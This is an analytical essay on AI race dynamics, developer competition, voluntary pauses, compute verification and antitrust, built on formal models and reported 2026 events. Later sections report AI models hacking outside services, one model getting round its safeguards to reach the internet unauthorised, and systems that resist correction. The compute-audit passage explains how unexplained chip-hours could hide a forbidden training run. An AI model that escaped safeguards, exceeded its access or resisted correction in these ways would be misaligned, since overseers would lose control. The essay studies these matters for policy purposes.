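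Karpf was writing about Amodei's September essay, and the November essay answers part of Karpf's criticism. Amodei now says that only a law can guarantee that every company complies, and he wants a government agency to be able to block training and lengthen the waiting period. Altman and Brockman likewise say society has to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't name an institution to make that decision. VandeHei and Allen point out that in the eleven weeks between Amodei's two essays, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House and Congress passed no new law.

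Legislation alone would not solve the problem of pay. Agencies also lose staff to the companies they regulate, and the people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the developers. A levy on all covered companies could help, if a public body collected the money and chose the evaluators. Two hundred evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue. Several developers would share the bill, and none could threaten to withdraw the funding.

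## Whether more developers means more risk-taking

The cases for a merger and for a cap both depend on the assumption that rivalry makes developers careless. Formal models of AI races mostly support this, in that total danger tends to rise with the number of developers. The models differ on whether each developer becomes more reckless, and in some, the size of the leader's lead matters more than the number of competitors.

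### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

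A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 4, skill can put two teams up to four points apart, while dropping every precaution gains a team only one point.

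The result also depends on whether the teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's. The last case is the easiest to derive.

Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins and the runner-up gets s(1 − e). The runner-up is indifferent when

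s − Δ = s(1 − e), or s = Δ/e.

The leader would lose the race if it took more care than this, and would gain nothing from the added risk if it took less. If Δ is larger than e, the leader can take full precautions and still win.

The number of teams matters here only because it affects Δ. If n points fall at random on a line of length µ, they cut it into n + 1 pieces with the same average length. One of those pieces is the gap between the top two teams, so its average is µ/(n + 1). As long as µ is no larger than e, the probability of disaster is therefore

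1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and his co-authors to a harsh setting, where skill matters little and the teams hate each other, and to a milder one.

| Teams | µ = 1, e = 1: no information | Own capability known | All capabilities known | µ = 4, e = 0.5: no information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% | 0% | 5% | 12% |
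| 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% | 0% | 4% | 27% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 91% | 20% | 34% | 44% |

In the harsh setting, most of the risk is already present with five teams. In the milder setting, the number of teams matters a lot when the teams can see one another, but going from two teams to five makes hardly any difference when they can't.

The model has several conditions in which extra teams do not raise the risk.

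- If teams know nobody's capability, they take full precautions until e × n exceeds µ. In the milder setting, that allows up to eight teams with no risk at all.
- If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can lower the risk. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat a large field. At e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two once µ passes about 3.8.
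- With the same information and very low enmity, a third team slightly lowers the risk even when skill matters little. Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams certainly make things worse when µ is low, but their formula has an exception when e is below one seventh.
- If skill doesn't matter at all, every team drops all its precautions, and there is no safety left for another team to erode. If nobody minds who wins, nobody has a reason to cut corners in the first place.

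When all capabilities are public and the teams care who wins, another team always adds risk on average. But that average is over random draws of capability, and a government deciding whether to merge companies faces a specific set of them. Suppose five companies have capabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, with e = 1. The gap between the top two is 0.05, so the risk is 95 percent. Closing the bottom three would leave the risk unchanged. Merging the top two, with no gain in capability, would widen the gap to 0.30 and cut the risk to 70 percent. Merging the bottom three into a company with a capability of 0.88 would raise the risk to 98 percent, even though only three companies would remain.

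These numbers are extreme because the slightest advantage wins the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) allows chance to affect who wins, and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. It also questions the result that information is harmful. Rivals compete harder when they learn that they are close but ease off when they learn that they are far apart, so openness can make a race safer when the outcome is fairly uncertain anyway.

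### What patent races add

Long before AI, economists studied the similar question of whether more competitors make firms spend more on research. Glenn Loury in 1979 and Tom Lee and Louis Wilde in 1980 both found that an invention arrives sooner when more firms compete for it, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether each firm spends more.

The difference comes from when firms pay. Let V be the value of the invention, h the rate at which a firm is likely to make it, a the combined rate of its rivals, r the interest rate and x the firm's spending. In Loury's model a firm pays once, at the start, and expects to gain

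hV/(a + h + r) − x.

In Lee and Wilde's model it pays x every year until somebody wins, and expects

(hV − x)/(a + h + r).

More rivals make a firm less likely to win in both models. In Loury's, a given investment still costs the same, so each firm spends less. In Lee and Wilde's, the race also ends sooner, so the firm stops paying earlier, which makes a high rate of spending more attractive.

For example, suppose that h grows with the square root of spending, and ignore interest. When the field grows from two firms to five, each firm in Loury's model cuts its spending by 36 percent, while each firm in Lee and Wilde's raises its yearly spending by 78 percent. The expected time to the invention still falls in both models, by half in Loury's and by more than two-thirds in Lee and Wilde's.

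AI developers both commit money at the start and decide how much to spend as they go. A long data centre lease resembles the upfront payment in Loury's model, since a company owes the money whether or not it wins. Deciding how many of its chips to use for research this month is closer to the ongoing spending in Lee and Wilde's model. More competitors might therefore discourage a company from signing its next lease but encourage it to use more of its existing chips for research. Neither model includes the possibility that the invention kills people, so faster invention is purely a benefit in both.

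### Models that put numbers on extra labs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. The winner gets a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. Delay reduces the danger by giving safety research more time to catch up. A lab accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative danger by more than a threshold, which rises with the number of labs.

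| Labs | Cut in danger needed to justify a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A single rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint profits would set the hurdle at 0.25 percent. Each lab's own hurdle is higher, partly because a lab that arrives early gains a lot by taking the prize from another lab, even though this adds nothing to the industry's total profits. Each lab also counts only its own share of the danger it creates, which raises its hurdle further.

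Gan fitted the model to a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which three companies race and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, so the levels in this table are not forecasts. The differences between the rows are more interesting, though they depend on the same scenario. The third lab adds 22 percentage points of risk, the fourth adds only 6, and a fifth adds none. This is because four labs already devote as much compute as they can to capability, with safety research held at 5 percent.

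The result that each lab races harder depends on an assumption about where danger comes from. In the table, the industry as a whole creates the same danger at a given level of research however many labs there are, so with more labs, each is responsible for a smaller part of it and cares less. Gan also tries assuming that every lab adds its own fixed amount of danger. The hurdle is then 7.5 percent with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 again with five, so each of five labs would push about as hard as each of two. Total risk still rises with every added lab from one to five in Gan's calculations, because there are more of them. Loury's result differs from Lee and Wilde's in the same way, in that the total goes up in both but the effort of each competitor may not.

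In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only up to a critical market size, beyond which they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

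This sounds irrational, but a firm that stays out suffers from a catastrophe as much as one that takes part. Suppose five companies are racing and a sixth is thinking of joining. The prize is worth 50, and a catastrophe would cost everyone 100. If the sixth company stays out, the chance of catastrophe is 19 percent and it expects to lose 19. If it joins, the chance rises to 20 percent, but it has a one-in-six chance of the prize if all goes well, so it expects

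0.8 × 50/6 − 0.2 × 100 ≈ −13.

A developer can join the race and still prefer that nobody had raced. A chief executive who warns of disaster while raising money for a larger data centre may be in this position, though several less flattering explanations also fit.

In this model, when the number of firms is below the critical size, giving each one more resources can make AGI safer as well as faster to develop, because firms with resources to spare put some of them into safety. Taking compute away from a field of two or three firms could therefore make AGI less safe. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

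### When rivals hold back

Competition can also make companies too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it privately and release it later. Releasing first wins customers, which can push the firms to release too early. But if private testing reveals little, each firm may prefer to let the other release first and learn from what goes wrong. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too late. At still higher probabilities, waiting is best for both.

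A race to the bottom is more likely in the model when the two firms' technologies are similar. If one firm's system turns out to be safe, a similar rival system is probably safe too, so the rival will be a serious competitor later and an early lead in customers is worth more. Today's leading AI systems are built in broadly similar ways, which by this reasoning makes a race to the bottom more likely.

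In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), whether firms race also depends on the level of danger. Two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety improves at a steady rate, and both risk losing everything once the more advanced AI gets ahead of what is safe. Both race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the only stable outcome is for the leader to stop and wait for safety to catch up. In between, either outcome is stable, so which one occurs can depend on what each firm expects the other to do.

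Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they deploy a model, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and his co-authors found that secrecy was safer. In their model, teams choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt a team to neglect safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other later, so visible progress discourages them from abandoning restraint. AI companies train one model after another and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation, except perhaps in the last few months before a takeoff.

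### One mistaken developer can be enough

More developers can mean more danger even if none of them is trying to beat the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who care only about the common good, each of whom can take a step that affects everybody. If each acts on personal judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because one person who overestimates its value is enough.

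Suppose it would be a mistake to publish the weights of a certain model, and each developer that has such a model has an independent probability p of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one of n developers publishes is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of taking a given risk, the chance that at least one takes it rises from 10 percent with one developer to 19 percent with two, 47 percent with six and 65 percent with ten. Publishing model weights is the clearest case, because nobody can take them back after one developer releases them.

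The chance is lower if the developers' judgements are correlated. If all six look at the same test results and always reach the same verdict, it stays at 10 percent, compared with 47 percent if they judge independently. If they share one verdict half of the time and judge independently the other half, it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 47, or about 28 percent. Some correlation is likely, because developers use similar tests and hire each other's staff. Correlation reduces the extra risk of having six developers instead of one, but it doesn't make any developer's judgement more reliable.

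A thoughtful developer could also allow for the unilateralist's curse. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains that if nobody else has acted, the others may have seen a problem. But if everyone holds back for this reason, their inaction carries no information, and acting looks reasonable again. The solution is for each developer to act on a favourable impression only some of the time.

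With 15 such agents, each right 75 percent of the time, an agent with a favourable impression should act on it only about 15 percent of the time. This lowers the chance that somebody takes a harmful step from almost 99 percent to about 43 percent, but leaves an 18 percent chance that nobody takes a good one. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time, so agents who can talk to each other should do so. These results assume that the agents want the same thing. A company that expects to profit from a release has another reason to trust its own optimistic judgement.

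### Each project as another draw

Every developer that builds a very capable system risks building one that has unintended goals and resists correction. Rendall and colleagues liken several powers each taking that risk to a game of Russian roulette. If each project carried an independent 5 percent risk, the chance that at least one would produce such a system would be 14 percent with three projects and 40 percent with ten.

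Here too, it is doubtful that projects fail independently. If systems go wrong because of a flaw in the training methods that everyone uses, then all the projects fail or none does, and ten are no more dangerous than one. But each company adds to the danger if systems go wrong because of that company's own mistakes. Nobody knows how much of the risk comes from each source, and Gan's two versions of the race differ on this same point.

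Counting projects instead of models may also be misleading. One project that trains ten successive generations of dangerous AI makes as many draws as ten projects that train one generation each. A merger reduces the number of draws only if the merged project trains fewer dangerous models than its members would have trained in total. That is plausible, since it would have no reason to build five versions of the same thing, but if it were in a hurry, it might build more generations than any one company could have afforded.

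Later projects add less risk than the formula implies if the first very powerful system is safe and helps people guard against the next ones, but more if later developers are more careless than the first.

### The race to the top

All these models leave out the possibility that a company could win by being safer. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a good practice, people notice, and its rivals have to copy it or explain why they haven't. His main example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Anthropic worked on it before it had any commercial use, which attracted researchers who cared about the subject, and other companies then built interpretability teams. Anthropic lost an advantage, but Amodei thinks the field gained.

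Competition for staff probably restrains risk-taking more than competition for customers does. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining publicly that safety had lost out to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks. Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI. If there were only one project, people like this would have to give up frontier work to leave, so their threats to leave would carry less weight.

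*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts AI with medicines, where companies compete fiercely but seldom cut safety to get ahead. A drug company that skimps on trials faces rejection by the regulator and enormous claims for damages, and doctors and insurers prefer drugs shown to be safe. Most AI products need no approval, and customers put less pressure on developers because they find it hard to tell whether a model is safe. If medicine is the model for competition that improves safety, such competition seems to depend on a regulator much more than on the number of companies.

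The Armstrong model illustrates Mowshowitz's objection that leading by example also draws others into the race. If the best company has a capability of 0.90 and the next has 0.60, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.30 at e = 1. If a safety-minded newcomer then arrives at 0.85, the leader's safety falls to 0.05 unless the newcomer persuades it to act differently. The newcomer has to be near the frontier for anybody to follow its example, but being that close to the leader also reduces the leader's safety.

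The newcomer's decision could still be right. If a reckless company would otherwise have filled the place at 0.85, a careful one does no harm by taking it and may do some good. Amodei's argument is strongest in an already crowded field, and his company's entry is harder to defend if the field would otherwise have had one clear leader.

### What companies have done

The models predict that close rivals will test less, and there is some evidence of this. Testers had about six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some new AI models, and linked this to competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both accounts may be right, since competitive pressure is also a reason to automate tests.

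In December 2025, after Google's Gemini had overtaken OpenAI's models on important benchmarks, Altman declared a "code red" and moved people from planned products to improving ChatGPT. This is good evidence that a rival's success can change a developer's priorities within days. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the people were moved from other products rather than safety work.

Developers have both strengthened and loosened their safety policies in response to competitors. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed with its own framework that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, much as Amodei's account would predict. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first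 that the risk had changed, and to say so publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, and Kaplan defended the change by pointing to competitors who were racing ahead.

Companies evidently copy each other's restraint and excuses. The clause in OpenAI's framework nearly makes the Armstrong model company policy, since it makes one developer's precautions depend on another's. A single careless company near the frontier could therefore lead a more careful one to loosen its rules, and a larger field is more likely to contain a careless company.

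Close competition evidently leaves developers some room for caution. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that OpenAI warned in its charter of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", but he also lists signs of cooperation, including a 2025 trial in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. More recently, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale and chose to delay its next model, both while rivals were close behind.

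Companies often cite foreign rivals. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a submission in which Google told the US government that "we are in a global AI competition" and complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to risk. Merging all the American developers would not weaken that argument, and might strengthen it.

None of these cases isolates the effect of the number of developers. Between 2023 and 2026 the field grew more crowded, but the models also became far more valuable, which might have led even a company with no close rival to hurry. Companies also have a motive to blame competitors when they drop a promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one. It finds only limited evidence on how well leading developers' voluntary safety measures work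 over time.

### Number and closeness

A developer's position in the race may affect its behaviour more than the number of competitors does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe kind. If companies behave similarly, the careless developer at any given time is likely to be one that has just lost ground. Frequent changes of leader would then be dangerous in themselves, because each change puts the former leader behind.

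A large gap between leader and follower isn't always safe either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when rivals are moderately hostile, a follower avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But when rivals are very hostile, a wider gap can make a disaster more likely, presumably because a follower that dreads the leader's victory has little to lose.

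More companies tend to mean a smaller gap between the top two, and in the Armstrong model this is the only way the number of companies affects risk when capabilities are public. The unilateralist's curse and the repeated draws depend instead on how many developers can build something dangerous, so a company nine months behind the leader counts in full once it can do so too. A merger of the top two would therefore do most to reduce competitive pressure at the front, while limits on who can obtain large amounts of compute would do more to reduce the number of developers capable of building something dangerous.

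Governments could also reduce the reward for arriving first. In Gan's model, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by about 2.5. If head starts mattered half as much, three labs would face a 49 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent. Removing one of the three labs instead would lower the chance from 75 to 53 percent. On these numbers, making it easy for customers to switch to a later and safer model would reduce the risk slightly more than a merger would.

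## Whether rival developers can keep to a shared limit

A shared limit could ease the competitive pressure on developers without reducing their number. But each developer may gain by breaking the limit while the others keep to it. Cartels have the same problem, and economists have a standard way of working out when cartel members will keep to their agreement.

### The cartel calculation

Suppose n identical firms sell the same product and agree on a high price, which earns them a combined profit of Π a month, or Π/n each. If one of them charges a cent less, it takes all the customers and earns almost Π that month. The others then drop their prices to cost, and nobody makes any profit again.

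Let δ be how much a firm values a dollar next month compared with a dollar today. A firm that keeps to the agreement gets Π/n every month, which is worth Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …), or Π/(n(1 − δ)). It has no reason to cheat if this is at least Π, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two firms can sustain the agreement if each values profit next month at least half as much as the same profit this month. With six firms, each must value it at least 83% as much. The threshold rises because a firm that cheats takes the whole market however many firms there are, while a complying firm's share shrinks as the cartel grows.

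Ordinary firms pass this test easily. At 10 percent interest a year, δ is about 0.99 a month, enough for a cartel of a hundred. AI developers would find it harder. Customers notice a lower price quickly, whereas a company can carry on a forbidden training run for months behind locked doors. If cheating stays hidden for k months, the condition becomes

δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The race might also end before anyone can retaliate against a developer that breaks the limit. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that somebody wins the race permanently, a developer should value a payoff next month at only about 0.94 of the same payoff this month.

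The table shows the lowest δ that sustains an agreement. The fine in the last column equals half of the industry's monthly profit.

| Developers | Others find out after one month | Others find out after four months | One month, plus a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

With a monthly discount factor of 0.94, ten developers could keep an agreement if they detected cheating within a month. If detection took four months, three developers could still keep it, but six could not. Slow detection is therefore more likely to break an agreement when there are more developers. A fine of this size would make six developers as likely to keep the agreement as three.

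Real developers differ in size. In the same model, a firm with a share s of the agreed profit needs δ ≥ 1 − s, so the smallest member is the most tempted to cheat. If profits followed the compute shares of the five big American developers, OpenAI would need a δ of at least 0.72 and SpaceXAI at least 0.90. The real difference is probably smaller, because a company with a tenth of the chips could not serve the whole market even if it cheated.

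Developers also have a reason for restraint that members of a price cartel lack, since breaking the limit could kill them. If developers believe that racing is dangerous enough, each may prefer to wait even without a threat of retaliation, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### When one breach could win everything

In the cartel model, a firm that cheats gains only a month's extra profit, but an AI developer that breaks a shared limit might gain a decisive lead, after which the others could no longer punish it.

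Suppose that keeping to the limit is worth 100 to a developer, an open race is worth 60, and winning outright is worth 500. A secret breach has a 20 percent chance of winning outright. Otherwise the others find out and the race resumes. The breach is worth

0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 60 = 148,

so the developer cheats. To deter it, the government would need to add an average fine of 60 whenever a breach failed.

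Inspectors who stop breaches early are much more useful than a large fine. If they halve a developer's chance of winning outright to 10 percent, the breach is worth 104, and an average fine of about 4.5 is enough to deter it. A fine also has to be large by the industry's standards. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, $1 billion is less than six days of revenue. Even then, a developer that had won outright might refuse to pay.

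Another advantage of a legal mandate over a voluntary agreement is that a regulator can punish the offender while everyone else keeps to the limit. A cartel punishes a cheat with a price war, which hurts every member. If AI developers punished a cheat by racing again, they would bring back the danger that the agreement was meant to reduce, so a developer might doubt that the others would do it.

### OpenAI's pauses

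Developers slowed some of their work several times in 2026, but never under a binding agreement. In June, Anthropic said it would spend the coming months bringing together governments, researchers and rivals to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could work (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). By mid-September, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google had all endorsed a potential pause (Olson, 2026, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*), but no joint pause followed.

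OpenAI had already paused part of its training unilaterally because its models had hacked Hugging Face and four other services in July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August, while smaller training continued. OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that it had not paused all research, training or products.

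A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It came after an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

OpenAI twice gave up about two weeks of its most important work despite close competition. But both times it had just lost control of its own models. A company in that position has good reasons to pause regardless of what its rivals do, including the risk of lawsuits or a worse incident. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would keep to a limit when nothing had gone wrong and a rival seemed about to overtake it.

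Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also paused some training around the start of September. Agreements between rivals usually begin with one company matching another's restraint, but Anthropic's own models had been involved in incidents, so it may have paused for the same reasons as OpenAI rather than in response to it.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

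Anthropic's decision in November to delay pretraining its next frontier model is better evidence of restraint, because Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough. It also reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance its models to alignment, security and monitoring, after moving dozens earlier.

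Anthropic limited the internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, which is the main focus of *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), but kept selling its existing models.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Effective compute grows by about 30 percent in six weeks if it grows tenfold a year, and by about 70 percent if it grows a hundredfold. A delay of that size matters when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. However, smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the delay, though far from all of it. Anthropic also had an unreleased model well ahead of anything it sold, which probably made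 the delay easier to accept. A company struggling to keep up might have decided differently.

The 14-day waiting period may be the best clue to how much competition discourages a company from waiting longer. It is less than a quarter of the 60 days or more that Amodei wants the law to require of every developer. The period may be shorter partly because the company is still experimenting with the idea. But if most of the difference comes from the fear of falling behind, a binding rule would make developers wait about four times as long as one company does voluntarily.

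None of these steps was conditional on what anyone else did, as steps under a shared limit would have to be. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". This is close to the strategy that sustains cooperation in the cartel model. The promise is untested, and the developer would have to decide which rivals are near the frontier and what evidence would be enough to show that they had slowed down or paused.

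### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Since Nvidia makes chips, the accord covers five frontier developers. The signatories agreed that developers should have four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

- controls on what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use
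- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the board that oversees all of this.

They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and left open the possibility of writing the measures into law later.

The accord has no penalty for breaches, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and self-police. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

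The accord shows that bitter rivals can agree on a text, and the outside auditors could later help to enforce a stricter agreement. But it does not limit capability, compute or speed, so a company gives up little by honouring it. It is therefore a poor test of whether developers would keep to a cap, since they could gain enormously by breaking one.

According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is a reason to doubt self-policing, since an internal team doesn't help rivals or the public if managers can ignore it.

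### Checking that rivals comply

Amodei thinks embedded evaluators are the key to verifying any promise to slow down. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), they would have offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

An evaluator with that access could notice a large training run starting, or find out whether researchers had waited 14 days before using a new model. But rivals would still have to trust the evaluator, since no company would let a competitor inspect it. Much of what the evaluator saw might also stay secret, as it did after METR's assessment of Anthropic. The evaluator could still certify that a company had kept to a shared limit without revealing how it trains its models.

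Finding evaluators that every developer trusts may be harder than getting developers to give them access. Olson reports that many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, accept free use of those companies' models, or take money from funders worried about existential risk. Critics point to many personal and financial ties between METR and Anthropic. A competitor might reasonably refuse to let such a group judge its compliance, even if the group were fair.

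Audited compute accounts rely less on personal trust. An auditor counts a company's chips, multiplies by the hours they ran, and asks the company to explain how it used the total chip-hours. Lifland and colleagues want third-party auditors with extensive internal access to check these accounts.

The accounts would have to be very accurate. A company with a million H100s has about 720 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million of them. If the company left 5 percent of its use unexplained, it could complete such a run in about two months without the auditor noticing. An auditor would therefore need to check individual workloads, at least at random, as well as the totals.

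Monitoring chips and data centres can catch a developer that hides a whole facility. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A six-month training run of 10^27 operations would take about 160,000 of these chips and 220 megawatts, which is hard to conceal from satellites and power companies. A run of 10^26 would need about 22 megawatts, no more than many factories use, and newer chips would need less power. At MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24, a violator could fit the machines into an ordinary building.

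Governments would therefore also have to know who buys the chips and where they go. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills aimed at restraining China, including one on chip security. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips that leave the United States. Location checks would help find smuggled chips, but a government would still need access to a data centre to learn whether a legal chip was serving customers or training a forbidden model.

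### Developers or their suppliers

Far fewer companies supply advanced chips than use them. Nvidia and Google design most of the chips used by the leading American developers, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of them. Whether a shared limit holds may therefore depend on the number of chip suppliers rather than the number of developers.

Adding developers still weakens an agreement in the way the cartel model predicts, because the developers decide whether to cheat. But a government could enforce the limit through the suppliers, and a handful of suppliers are easier to watch than ten developers and their data centres.

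The threat to cut off a developer's compute would be serious. OpenAI's spending on compute grows about threefold a year, so a year without new chips could leave it with about a third of the compute it had planned. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent their machines, and a cloud company could switch those off the same day, which would punish a violator much faster than a court could.

However, suppliers would have conflicts of interest as enforcers. A chip maker has reason not to enforce a cap on compute, because the cap would reduce demand for its chips. Google both supplies Anthropic and competes with it, so the power to decide that Anthropic had broken the limit would give Google an excuse to cripple a rival. Nobody could cut off Google as easily, because it designs its own chips and owns its own data centres.

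Suppliers that agreed among themselves to boycott a developer would also risk breaking competition law, so a government would have to hold the power to cut off supply. It could order suppliers to stop supplying the developer, and it could hear the developer's appeal. Suppliers would then matter mainly because a government can enforce a limit through them, and less as parties to the agreement.

### The antitrust problem

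Competitors that agree to slow down may be forming an illegal cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

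Within a week, four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The suit, filed on 18 September, seeks an injunction and triple damages. The alleged harm is that paying subscribers might get worse products if development slows, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

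The plaintiffs, who have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they say the request for a waiver suggests that the companies knew the antitrust risk, and that the decision to go ahead suggests intent.

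Public statements are the easiest way for rivals to show each other that they are willing to slow down, but whatever the merits of the suit, the same statements can become evidence of a conspiracy. Each company can lawfully decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did in November, but it can't then count on the others to follow.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration thinks the companies want protection from competitors. In the *Washington Monthly* article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and suggest other ways to organise safety talks.

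For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists whether competitors that slow down for safety need special protection. They too mostly opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Department of Justice can issue a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can give an advisory opinion. One contributor warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

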